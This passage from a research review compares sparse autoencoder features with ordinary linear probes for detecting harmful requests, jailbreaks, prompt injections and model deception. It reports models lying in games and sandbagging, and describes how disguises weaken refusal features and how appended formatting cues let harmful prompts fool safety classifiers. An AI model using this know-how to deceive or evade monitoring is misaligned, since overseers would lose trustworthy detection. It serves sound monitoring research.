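Single features did much worse and couldn't even fit the training prompts. The researchers used 4,046 labels to search the whole dictionary and found no feature that separated the two classes well. A feature chosen by its description, or with a handful of labels, could not have separated these prompts any better. This is strong evidence against using one ready-made feature for the task.

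Combining features helped, and probes with five or more came close to the ordinary probe's performance. With about 20 features, they could fit the training set and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the familiar kinds. They did clearly worse on the shifted prompts, while the ordinary probe did almost as well as before. Smith and colleagues had predicted the opposite. Selecting features by mean difference and with an L1 penalty gave similar results.

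They then checked whether the dictionary lacked features for conversations. The original *Gemma Scope* SAEs were trained on ordinary text, which contains few exchanges between a user and an assistant. Training new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuning the old ones on it worked about equally well, and closed roughly half the gap to the ordinary probe. In some cases, the best single feature from the fine-tuned SAEs came close to the ordinary probe on the shifted prompts. Adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no clear difference, so training on the relevant examples was not enough to produce a good feature for harmful intent.

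Another experiment separated the effect of using few features from the effect of the SAE itself. Smith and colleagues trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This probe had as many weights and training labels as the probe on the original activations, so any drop in performance had to come from information the SAE had removed or distorted. The table shows how much lower this probe's AUROC was than the original probe's.

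| SAE | Training prompts | New prompts of familiar kinds | Shifted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original *Gemma Scope* | 0.00087 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on chat data | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The loss was negligible on familiar prompts. On shifted prompts, reconstruction with the original SAE raised the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order from about one in 1,000 to about one in 20, an increase that tests on familiar data alone would have missed. The reconstruction apparently kept enough cues to identify familiar harmful prompts but lost some of the information that remained useful when the prompts changed.

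Max-pooling gave only a small advantage here, unlike in Anthropic's experiments. Smith and colleagues think the model gathers information about a prompt's harmfulness at the token that ends the user's turn, so a probe on that token alone misses little. They also speculate that an attention-pooled probe would have done well.

The ordinary probe benefited indirectly from the SAE, because the researchers had already used SAE features to remove spurious formatting differences from the data. Without that cleaning, the probe might have transferred less well.

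### Explanations for the gap

Smith and colleagues considered several explanations and suspected that more than one was correct. The most serious for SAEs is that the model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. If so, even a perfect dictionary would lack a small set of features that matched the labels, while an ordinary probe could still add up many weak signals. Better SAE training would not help, and sparse probes may be unable to detect some of the concepts that safety researchers care about most.

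The ordinary probe transferred almost perfectly to harmful requests that other people had collected. That would be surprising if the labels mainly reflected one group's judgments, so this is some evidence against the concern that the labels may depend too much on the labelers' values to match anything definite in the model.

The SAE could also be the cause, because its dictionary may distort or leave out concepts that are clear in the model. A sparse probe would then have to approximate them with the available features. The reconstruction experiment directly supports this explanation, since the SAE did lose useful information. That loss can't account for the whole result, though, because the information that survives in the reconstruction may still be spread over too many features for a sparse probe to use.

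A dictionary may also have features for spurious patterns that are as clean as its features for the real concept. Training a sparse probe then does not favor the right ones. A person could remove the irrelevant features by hand, but cleaning the dataset had already had much of the same effect, and it had helped both kinds of probe.

Later work on disguised text suggests how a sparse probe could fail even when it has relevant features. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (Mei and Ma, 2026) presented the same requests in different contexts and formats and recorded which features changed. In all 27 SAEs tested, adding context or a format wrapper changed the features more, and in a more consistent direction, than small edits to punctuation or wording. Mei and Ma also trained two safety classifiers on features, using 1,200 labeled prompts. When they changed how a prompt was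 presented, 20 features accounted for about half of the total contributions to the change in the classifiers' scores. A jailbreak also changes the context around a request, so it could affect a feature probe in the same way. Mei and Ma did not run the same test on raw activations, so their results don't show that ordinary probes are less affected.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that the Google DeepMind experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts, not how well SAEs decompose activations. Even if an SAE found every concept in the model, he said, sparse probes on its features might not generalize better than ordinary probes. He thinks it would be fairer to let a person choose which features a classifier may use, based on their understanding of those features. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the post, replied that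 people care about detecting harmful intent, so a method that fails at it loses some of its practical justification. He would have been happy with a close second place, but thought a large gap meant that the SAEs had not found the right concepts, either because "harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck".

Nanda's argument is more relevant to saving labels, because an engineer who needs a working detector gains nothing from a good decomposition that doesn't provide one. Marks's objection matters more for predicting whether better SAEs would change the result. If he is right, even large improvements in SAE training might not produce better sparse probes.

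A commenter on the post suggested that the model's concept of harmful intent may not quite match the benchmark's definition. If that concept agrees with the labels on 98% of prompts, a feature that captures it perfectly will disagree with them on the other 2%, and it may do worse on new data if borderline cases are more common there. An ordinary probe doesn't have this problem because it is trained to fit the benchmark's definition. The commenter proposed a fairer test, predicting the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse.

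### Intent and refusal

Two months later, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) published an experiment close to that proposal in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for features that cause Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests. For each of seven categories of harm, they used labeled prompts to find a direction associated with refusal, took the ten features in each layer closest to it, and kept those with the largest effect on whether the model began to refuse.

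Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category of harm. The others were specific to some kinds, such as violence or drugs. The shared features controlled refusal more directly, and the specific ones triggered them. Suppressing the specific features reduced the activity of the shared ones by about half in both models, while suppressing random features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama.

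This fits the idea that the model has no single concept of harmful intent. It seems to have separate features for different kinds of harm, and the features these categories share concern the model's response. But the search began with features close to the refusal direction, so it could have missed a general harmfulness feature that points in a different direction.

Yeo and colleagues trained two probes on openly harmful and harmless prompts, one using the shared refusal features and the other using all the raw activations from a single layer. They tested both on openly harmful requests and on disguised ones that the model had complied with. On Gemma, the feature probe had an average accuracy of 86% and the raw-activation probe 68%. On Llama, the averages were 75% and 51%.

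This test labeled disguised requests "harmless" because the model had not refused them, so it measured refusal rather than intent. The figures therefore don't show that features can detect disguised requests. The last column of the table below shows what the scores would be with the same requests labeled harmful, as Smith and colleagues labeled them.

| Model | Probe | Openly harmful | Disguised, counted as harmless | Disguised, counted as harmful |
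|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Raw activations | 85% | 52% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 88% | 85% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Raw activations | 97% | 3% | 97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 83% | 66% | 34% |

Changing the label from compliance to harmful intent reverses the ranking of the probes. On Llama, the ordinary probe flagged almost every disguised request as harmful. This made it seem to fail completely at recognizing compliance, but it is what a detector of harmful intent should do. The features chosen for refusal detected intent poorly because jailbreaks work by keeping the model from refusing.

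Yeo and colleagues also compared the disguised requests that Llama complied with to plain versions of the same requests. The disguise reduced the activity of the refusal features by 40%, but it reduced the activity of the features for kinds of harm by only 10%. In Gemma, the reductions were 73% and 49%. At least in Llama, most of the information about harm remained even when the disguise worked.

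*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for refusal features by comparing harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. Harm and refusal always occur together in such a sample, so the comparison can't show which of the two a feature tracks. Detecting intent also requires examples of harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused.

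### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

Alongside the harmful-intent results, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to fundamental SAE research "for the moment". The probing experiment was one reason. Other groups had also reported disappointing results from using SAEs to steer models and remove knowledge from them, and problems such as absorption and missing features had become clearer. The few successes against good baselines seemed to involve rather narrow tasks. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, convincing uses should not be so hard to find.

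The team expected to keep using SAEs to explore data and investigate unexplained behavior, and considered further work on their known flaws worthwhile. It planned to spend more time comparing models with one another and studying both models deliberately trained to deceive and models that reason before answering.

The company kept producing SAEs. *Gemma Scope 2* came out about nine months later, and its tuning on conversations was consistent with the team's advice to train on ordinary text before fine-tuning on some chat data.

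### Holding out whole datasets

The ordinary probe's AUROC of 0.999 was unusually high for new kinds of prompt. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that probes for malicious prompts were more than 98% accurate on familiar data, but their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on new data. The probes had learned superficial patterns, such as trigger words and the phrasing of instructions. Google DeepMind's training prompts included harmless tasks that contained harmful words, which made such patterns less useful. This may be one reason why the ordinary probe transferred so much better.

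Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this kind of failure more systematically. He combined 18 datasets totaling about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material that a model processes, such as emails. He trained probes on all but one dataset, tested them on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. Each probe therefore had at least 90,000 training labels, none from the dataset it was tested on.

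On Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary probe on raw activations had an AUROC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. With whole datasets held out, it fell to 0.912. A probe on all 131,072 features of an SAE reached only 0.838. The ordinary probe used layer 31 and the feature probe used layer 27, but this doesn't explain the gap, because an ordinary probe at layer 27 was 82.3% accurate, compared with 81.8% at layer 31 and 74.5% for the feature probe.

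Much of the gap comes from one dataset, BIPIA, which contains malicious instructions inside emails, code and tables. The ordinary probe was 63% accurate on it, compared with 26% for the feature probe. With 15,000 prompts, BIPIA accounts for about 5 of the 7 percentage points by which the feature probe trailed in overall accuracy. It also supplies 29% of all the malicious prompts, so it must affect the AUROC substantially too. Results on BIPIA depended strongly on the layer, and the ordinary probe's accuracy was 60% at layer 27 but 14% at layer 25. The feature probe was more accurate on 9 of the 17 test datasets (Fomin merged two of the original 18).

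BIPIA is also of little use for testing whether probes detect users' harmful intent, since the user is the victim of the attack. Three of the other datasets consist mostly or entirely of harmful user requests, open or disguised, and the probes performed about equally well on these.

| Dataset | Raw activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| HarmBench | 42.8% | 36.2% |
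| WildJailbreak | 78.6% | 80.7% |

For harmful intent, the result is closer to a tie than to a clear loss for features. Both probes also missed more than half of the HarmBench requests, which shows how far performance can fall on a dataset when training includes none of its prompts.

Which probe was more accurate overall depended on the model. On Llama 3.3 70B, with both probes at the same layer, the ordinary probe was 83.0% accurate and the feature probe 81.2%. On Gemma 3 27B, with a dictionary from *Gemma Scope 2*, the feature probe was more accurate, at 76.2% against 68.3%. The threshold may explain part of that difference. The ordinary probe on Gemma ranked prompts slightly better than the one on Llama 3.1 8B, with an AUROC of 0.920, yet its accuracy was 13.5 points lower. This suggests that the default threshold of 0.5 was a poor choice for that probe. Comparing AUROCs on Gemma would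 show whether the features ranked the prompts better.

Fomin's results are also consistent with the explanation that a dictionary represents spurious patterns as cleanly as real concepts. He trained classifiers to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and they were 96.6% accurate with features but 86.4% accurate with raw activations from the same layer. A probe that recognizes the dataset can predict a prompt's label without detecting malice. This may partly explain Gallifant and colleagues' positive results on jailbreaks and harmful prompts. Fomin's feature probes had a similar score on familiar jailbreak data, but it fell when he left whole datasets out of training.

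### SAEGuardBench

*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a 2026 preprint by Rahman, reports a much more consistent advantage for raw activations. It introduces SAEGuardBench, which compares eight detection methods on six datasets and four models.

| Model | Raw activations (AUROC) | SAE features (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.922 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.867 | 0.477 |
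| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.949 |

The score of 0.477 is slightly worse than guessing and should be read with caution. The pattern the probe learned may have been reversed in the test data, or there may have been an error, such as using an SAE on activations unlike those it was trained on. Fomin got 0.838 with features from the same model in a demanding test, so the low score is unlikely to be typical of the features. The largest gap in the table is therefore the least reliable. The gap was smallest on the 70B model, which also had the smaller gap of Fomin's two Llama models.

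Rahman attributes the gap to the weakness of the squared-error loss described earlier, and argues that some of the low-variance directions it neglects separate harmful from harmless prompts. In his analysis of a safety-related subspace, one such direction accounted for 13% of the variance in the SAE's reconstruction but 58% of the variance in the residual. This explanation fits the losses that Smith and colleagues measured on reconstructions, and the finding by Bricken and colleagues that adding the residual closed the gap.

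He recommends using a raw-activation probe to detect harmful prompts and SAE features only to explain why the probe flagged them, so the SAE has to run only on flagged prompts. In his tests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.957 on held-out jailbreak datasets, and 98% of harmful prompts had a safety-related concept among their ten most active features. Judging the explanations would also require knowing how often harmless prompts have such a feature, because an explanation that applies to almost any prompt is not informative. The method needs as many labels as an ordinary probe because it uses an ordinary probe for detection.

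### Probes that respond to alarming words

Underperforming an ordinary probe matters less if that probe doesn't really detect intent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) examines this using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless requests contain the same alarming words as harmful ones. For example, a programmer might ask how to kill a computer process. Tsatsos trained ordinary probes on four models and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. The probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's, so the activations contained information about harm beyond the choice of words.

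On prompts from other sources, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they were partly responding to how a prompt sounds. They were trained on only 450 labeled prompts, about a ninth as many as Google DeepMind used, and none of the 450 were jailbreaks. More varied training data might have reduced the false alarms.

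Those 450 labels remained useful when the model changed. Tsatsos applied each probe unchanged to two further-trained versions of the original model, and the AUROC on XSTest never fell by more than 0.011. An engineer could therefore keep an existing probe through this kind of update without labeling more prompts or using a dictionary.

An engineer may not need to train a probe to detect plainly harmful requests. Fomin also asked Llama 3.1 8B whether each prompt was safe, which requires no labeled examples. This method caught 86% of the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench while flagging 4.4% of harmless prompts. The ordinary probe caught 67% at the same false alarm rate, despite being trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples from other datasets. Asking the model caught 60% of jailbreaks, about the same as the probe's 63%, but only 7% of prompt injections hidden in other material, compared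 with 65% for the probe. Results for these injections also depended heavily on how Fomin worded the question. In a separate test on a smaller sample, four versions caught between 11% and 93% of them, and the version with the highest rate flagged 19% of harmless prompts. An engineer would need labeled prompts to choose the best wording.

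## Detecting deception

Ordinary probes often worked well for harmful intent, but they are a weaker baseline for deception because they may detect only the kind of lie in their training data. Labels for deception are also harder to get, since whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. A ready-made dictionary feature for deception would therefore save more work than one for harmful intent.

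### Deception features in a lying game

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma et al., 2025) comes closest to testing dictionary features without labels. It adapts a party game in which one player secretly leads a minority faction and wins by getting elected president. The model receives a made-up transcript of the first five rounds, in which it has this role. In the sixth round, the other players demand to know which side it is on, and it has to answer in a speech. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

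The researchers then roughly followed the rung 0 procedure. They searched the feature descriptions in a *Gemma Scope* dictionary of about 16,000 features for words such as "deception" and "falsehood", and checked whether the matching features were active on the lies. Features described as deception and betrayal, deception and manipulation, falsehoods in political speech, and misinformation in the news were inactive on most of the lies they examined. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions was reliably active.

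One likely reason is that these features respond to text about deception. A player who falsely claims to be a Liberal uses the same words as an honest Liberal, without mentioning lying. A description based on short snippets can easily fail to distinguish a feature for stories about liars from a feature for lying.

The evidence is thin, though. DeLeeuw and colleagues ran between 2 and 30 games per model and don't report an AUROC or detection rate for any feature, or how active the features were on honest speeches. The secrecy feature may have been active simply because the game is about secrets. Without a labeled probe for comparison, we can't tell whether another method would have found something the features missed. The prompt also tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so the lie may be closer to role-play than to strategic deception, in which case an inactive deception feature could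 be correct.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried steering Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features related to deception. Turning down any one of them did not stop the model from lying, whereas turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. A feature can detect a behavior without controlling it, so the steering failures are weak evidence about whether these features could work as detectors. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports cases in which success at detecting deception did not match success at controlling it.

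### Deception or its topic

In a second experiment, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information. They sorted the responses by whether the model made the trade, found a trade without making it, or refused. In plots of the feature strengths, the trades and the refusals formed separate clusters. The researchers concluded that unlabeled activations contain a usable signal, but "unlabeled" here means that they did not rely on the features' descriptions. They found the features that differed most by comparing average strengths between trades and refusals. This is the mean-difference rule, and it requires a label for every response.

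The top features concerned quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. We would expect this if the features tracked the content of the response, since an order to buy shares contains a quantity and a refusal is likely to mention the rules. Making an illegal trade also differs from lying about it, since a model can trade openly, or refuse and then lie about something else. A test for deception would keep the trade fixed and compare honest and dishonest reports of it.

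In *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had more success with individual features. They picked features using labeled pairs in which a model answered questions under an instruction to be honest or dishonest, then tested them on another game, in which "impostors" secretly kill "crewmates" while pretending to be one of them. Two features distinguished impostors from crewmates well. Since the game differs from the question-answering data, this is some evidence that dictionaries contain deception features that carry over to new settings.

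But the researchers selected these two features using the labels, not the descriptions, and impostors differ from crewmates in their instructions and available actions as well as their honesty. The researchers' own linear probes show how much these differences can affect a probe's score. The AUROC was 1.0 with access to the whole prompt, including the system prompt, but 0.653 with access to only the player's chosen action, although it reached 0.984 on actions that involved speaking. Ordinary probes trained on a different set of honest and dishonest statements scored 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception in the game, so the features could do only slightly better.

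### Four kinds of lie

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares features and raw activations more directly. It uses four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest replies written by open models. In the convincing game, a model has to persuade the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the gender secret, a model that knows the user's gender denies knowing it. In the other two, a model is asked about dangerous biology or hacking and, under pressure from a harmful context, either chooses an answer it believes is wrong or denies knowing the answer.

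The researchers trained probes on activations from Gemma 2 27B and on all 131,072 features of a *Gemma Scope* dictionary for the same layer, which puts the feature probes on rung 3. Both kinds of probe used the same training labels, including 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. They trained one probe on the tokens of the reply and another on a follow-up in which the user asks whether the last response was deceptive and the researchers fill in the answer "No". For an upper bound, they trained a third probe on the same follow-up tokens, but with labels from half of each test dataset, and tested it on the other half. Each cell gives the AUROC for raw activations, then for features.

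| Kind of lie | Reply, other labels | Follow-up, other labels | Follow-up, labels from the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Gender secret | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Wrong answer under pressure | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denial of dangerous knowledge | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.43 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

Probes on both representations transferred at about chance level or below, except for the reply probes on the convincing game. Switching from raw activations to features never changed a score in the table by more than 0.05, while training on labels from the test dataset, with the same model and follow-up tokens, raised the score by 0.08 to 0.46. Both representations therefore contained the information that separates the lies from the honest replies, and the probes missed it because their training labels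 did not cover that kind of lie. More elaborate probes, including one that could use products of activations, did not consistently help.

This improvement may overstate how much better the probes detect lies. The lies in Liars' Bench come from four models other than Gemma 2 27B. Moustafa and colleagues don't describe having Gemma write its own replies, so its activations probably show how it processes other models' lies. This matters most for the gender secret, which only specially trained copies of other models have. A probe that still scores 0.77 on this dataset is probably using differences in topic or wording between the honest and dishonest conversations. Probes trained on labels from the test dataset may therefore have learned to recognize the dataset's quirks as well as its lies.

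The same pattern appears when models process their own lies. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary probes on Llama 3.3 70B, using one dataset at a time. The probes averaged 0.983 on the dataset that supplied their labels and 0.732 on five others. When the researchers combined labels from every dataset except the one being tested, the average rose to 0.850, so broader labels help even with a kind of lie they don't include.

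Additional labels may keep helping even when the dataset is already large. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on up to 153,000 labeled transcripts from 28 families of data, and detection of sabotage in new settings was still improving at the largest size. But mixing kinds of lie is not enough by itself. When Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or all three, the full mixture never performed best.

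### Whether deception is one thing

According to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, deception would be easiest to detect in a model with a single deception feature that must activate whenever the model deceives. Such a feature may not exist. They give the example of a system that looks up cached responses. Some of its answers might count as strategic deception based on its behavior, but nothing inside the system would distinguish them from the others. Language models are not lookup tables, but the example shows that a system can behave deceptively without a matching internal pattern.

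A probe can fail to transfer between datasets even when all lies share a direction, so the failures described above don't show that there is no general pattern. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and lies differ from honest statements by (1, 3) on average in one dataset and by (1, −3) in another. A difference-of-means probe trained on the first dataset uses the direction (1, 3). Along it, lies in the second dataset score 8 points lower on average than honest statements, because 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8. Averaging the two differences gives (1, 0), along which lies score higher on average in both datasets.

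Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to tell true from false statements of five types, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts within fiction. Each probe transferred well to the other types but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In one, the model switched to a wrong answer because the user preferred it. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements and a true one counted as the lie. A single probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists.

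The model's later training also affects how much different kinds of lies have in common. Probes trained on factual and other ordinary truths had an AUROC of 0.74 on lies told to please the user in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 in the chat version. Ying and colleagues think chat training moved the model's representation of these lies away from those of other lies. An engineer whose deception detector was built before chat training may therefore need new labels afterward.

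Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, put more weight on the differences. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B by pairing each factual statement with an honest and a deceptive instruction. They wrote versions of these instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and partial truths, and tested the probes on ten datasets.

| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
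|---|---|
| Standard honest and deceptive instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate examples | 0.721 |
| Best-matched probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because the researchers chose each of those probes by its score on the test dataset. They also generated a test set for each kind of deception, so that they knew in advance which probe should match. The matched probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds but ranked among the top three for only 8. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave scores that correlated at 0.84 or higher, which suggests that they use much the same direction. Probes trained on labels from the same dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, far above even the probes from the best-matched instructions.

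Other results also suggest partial overlap. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception probe can transfer between models from different families. But the prompts for lies were longer than the honest ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, transfer remained good between two families but collapsed or reversed in some pairings with a third. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly. At its usual threshold, however, it flagged only 9% of an 8B model's unprompted lies and 2% of a 70B model's. The missed lies were subtle, so this gap may reflect how hard they are to detect as well as a difference in how the models represent the two kinds of lies.

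Differences in wording can also look like a shared pattern. In 125 of the 139 lies about dangerous knowledge in the Llama data that Al Zami and colleagues used, the model denied knowing the answer, while in most honest replies it claimed to know it. A rule that flags denials would have an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. A probe that has learned to associate "I don't know" with honesty would rank the same replies backwards, which may explain the scores below 0.5 in the last row of the comparison on Gemma 2.

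Even if a dictionary contains the general feature, the main difficulty is finding it. In the two-number example, an SAE might learn features along (1, 0) and (0, 1) without any labels. An engineer with labels only from the first dataset would see average differences of 1 and 3 along these features, so the mean-difference rule would choose (0, 1), which fails on the second dataset. More labels of the same kind would only make that choice more certain. The engineer needs either labels from other kinds of lie or some other reason to prefer the general feature, which a description of the feature could provide.

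### Descriptions as a filter

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) used descriptions this way, but with principal components instead of SAE features. Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the activations vary along them, and finding them requires no labels. Yoo and Skapars computed the first 100 from Llama 3.1 8B's replies in simple role-play scenarios that gave the model a chance to lie.

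The researchers showed GPT-5-mini the eight examples at each end of every component and had it describe the contrast. They also had it rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere, and told it to give low ratings to surface cues such as particular phrases. No component scored above 6. The researchers kept the 19 that scored 6 in two separate runs and trained an ordinary logistic regression on them, using labels from the role-play scenarios.

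They tested it on reports by a simulated trader who may hide the use of inside information, and on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly at a task. For comparison, they also chose components using labels from the new task but still trained the probe's weights on role-play.

| New task | All activations | 19 components chosen by description | Components chosen with the new task's labels |
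|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The descriptions recovered 78% of the possible improvement on the first task and 25% on the second. On a third task, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874 and the choice of components made little difference. The 19 components with the most variance did much worse on the two tasks in the table, so the improvement did not come just from using fewer directions. Choosing the components that the role-play probe weighted most heavily didn't help either, which fits the two-number example.

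With this method, an engineer can decide which directions to trust without labels from the new task. The label-based choice used 255 clearly honest or deceptive reports and 621 sandbagging examples. The method still needs a labeled dataset to train the probe's weights. Here GPT-4o labeled 371 role-play replies, and Yoo and Skapars dropped the 140 it labeled ambiguous, leaving 231. An engineer would also need labels from the new task to find out whether the method had worked, since the difference between the two results shows that this is hard to predict.

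GPT-5-mini's ratings were far from perfect. It gave a 3 to a component that contrasted medical leave with project updates. That rating seems reasonable, but the label-based search had chosen the component for both tasks. One of the components it rated 6 separates hedged, defensive wording from plainer replies, and would presumably also flag people who are just being polite. But a poor description does less damage here than at rung 0, because it adds or removes only one direction out of many, and the labels can still reduce the weight of a bad one.

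The method is close to what Marks proposed for harmful intent, where a person would decide which features a classifier may use. Nobody has yet shown that it works as well with SAE features on deception. Filtering features by description barely helped the "living room" probe on French text, because the probe's most relevant feature was not active there. A principal component has no threshold, so it still gives a score on unfamiliar text. SAE features may be easier to describe, but they can be inactive on a new kind of lie.

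### Role-play in place of labeled lies

Al Zami and colleagues built a deception detector without labeled lies from the tasks where they wanted to use it. They had each model answer the same 30 questions in 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles, averaged the activations for each role, and subtracted the honest average from the deceptive one. The assigned roles serve as labels, although the researchers call the method label-free. Another language model also checked whether the replies stayed in character. Assigning roles is far easier than finding out what a model believes, and an engineer can generate thousands of such labels.

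On Llama 3.3 70B, the resulting direction had an average AUROC of 0.916 across datasets, compared with 0.732 for ordinary probes trained on one dataset at a time. It also beat those probes on two other models but did worse on Qwen 2.5 72B, at 0.453 against 0.559. Much of its advantage over a probe trained on several datasets came from a dataset of lies about dangerous knowledge, nearly all of which are denials. Without that dataset, the two were nearly equal on Llama, at 0.917 and 0.915.

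To remove the effect of wording, the researchers compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies that all consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." The role-play direction scored 0.721, within the range that random directions reached on the same replies. Another direction scored 0.793. The researchers found it by writing the same denial after questions the model could answer and after questions nobody could, then taking the difference in average activations. This direction is closer to what makes the denial a lie, which is that the model knows the answer. It failed the same test on Gemma 3 27B, although that test included only 34 lies. In a stricter comparison of six detectors, with thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none caught more than 47% of the lies on any of the four models.

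## Using features to find faults in data and models

In the tests so far, the engineer knew which concept to detect. Features have a better record at finding patterns that nobody had thought to label. Finding these patterns matters for ordinary probes too, because a probe trained on faulty data learns the faults.

### Reading the top features

The researcher ranks features with the mean-difference rule, then reads the top features' descriptions and the texts on which they are most active, rather than training a classifier on them. In a set of harmful and harmless prompts, a feature for weapons belongs near the top of the list, but a feature for bullet points there suggests a spurious correlation. A researcher who has already trained a feature probe can examine the features with the largest weights instead.

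This method helps the engineer avoid training a detector on labels that would make it learn the wrong thing. It doesn't directly reduce the number of labels needed, because the ranking uses the dataset's existing labels.

The dictionary can come from a different model than the one the probe will monitor. As Smith and colleagues point out, the faults are in the text, so an engineer can look for them with a model such as Gemma 2, which already has SAEs, before training a probe on a larger model.

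### Misleading cues

Bricken and colleagues found a misleading cue in the synthetic prompts used to train their bioweapons classifiers. A feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" was active on instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or italics for headers. In three of the synthetic datasets, it was active in 10% to 15% of the examples, most of them harmless. Several test sets shared this pattern, so a classifier could rely on the cue and still score well on them. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, its performance fell on most of the synthetic datasets but not on human-written prompts.

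To attack the classifiers with this cue, they wrote three endings that asked for things like a short abstract or about 2,000 words with references, and added each to 300 harmful prompts. Almost all of the 900 resulting prompts passed as harmless. The attack worked on both the raw-activation classifier and the feature classifier, so both had learned the cue.

For comparison, Bricken and colleagues looked for cues in the individual raw activation dimensions with the largest weights. The texts with the highest values on these dimensions often ended with phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", but adding such phrases to harmful prompts fooled the classifiers far less often. Single dimensions are a weak baseline, as they were for max-pooling. A stronger baseline would be to run the whole probe over a large collection of ordinary text and read the passages it scores highest. Bricken and colleagues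 did not report trying this, so we don't know whether it would have exposed the formatting cue.

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early dataset was active on question marks. The harmful prompts were all instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions, so a probe could have done well by flagging everything that wasn't a question. The team also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and edited the datasets to remove them. They doubted they would have noticed the question marks using linear probes alone, unless they had read through the prompts. They suspected a simpler method would have worked, but did not test one. Ranking tokens by how much more often they occur in one class than in the other would presumably have put the question mark near the top.

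Kantamneni and colleagues used a dictionary feature to find a fault in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, then tested whether a simpler method would also reveal it. The feature separated the two kinds of text with an AUROC of 0.82, even though it was mainly active on periods and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a period and the human texts in a space. Because the probes used only the last token, they could often tell the texts apart by this difference alone. The researchers then ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and it also scored punctuation highest, so they could have found the fault without a dictionary.

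However, an ordinary probe has only one direction, so its top-scoring passages may show only its strongest cue. Kantamneni and colleagues note that a dictionary can separate several cues of different importance. Separating them could have helped at Google DeepMind, where the prompts' formatting differed in more than one way.

### Probes trained on cleaned data

The cleaning at Google DeepMind complicates the comparison between features and probes on harmful intent, because the dictionary may account for part of the ordinary probe's near-perfect score. Smith and colleagues say this slightly biased the comparison against SAEs, but they didn't report the probe's score on uncleaned prompts, so we can't tell how large the effect was.

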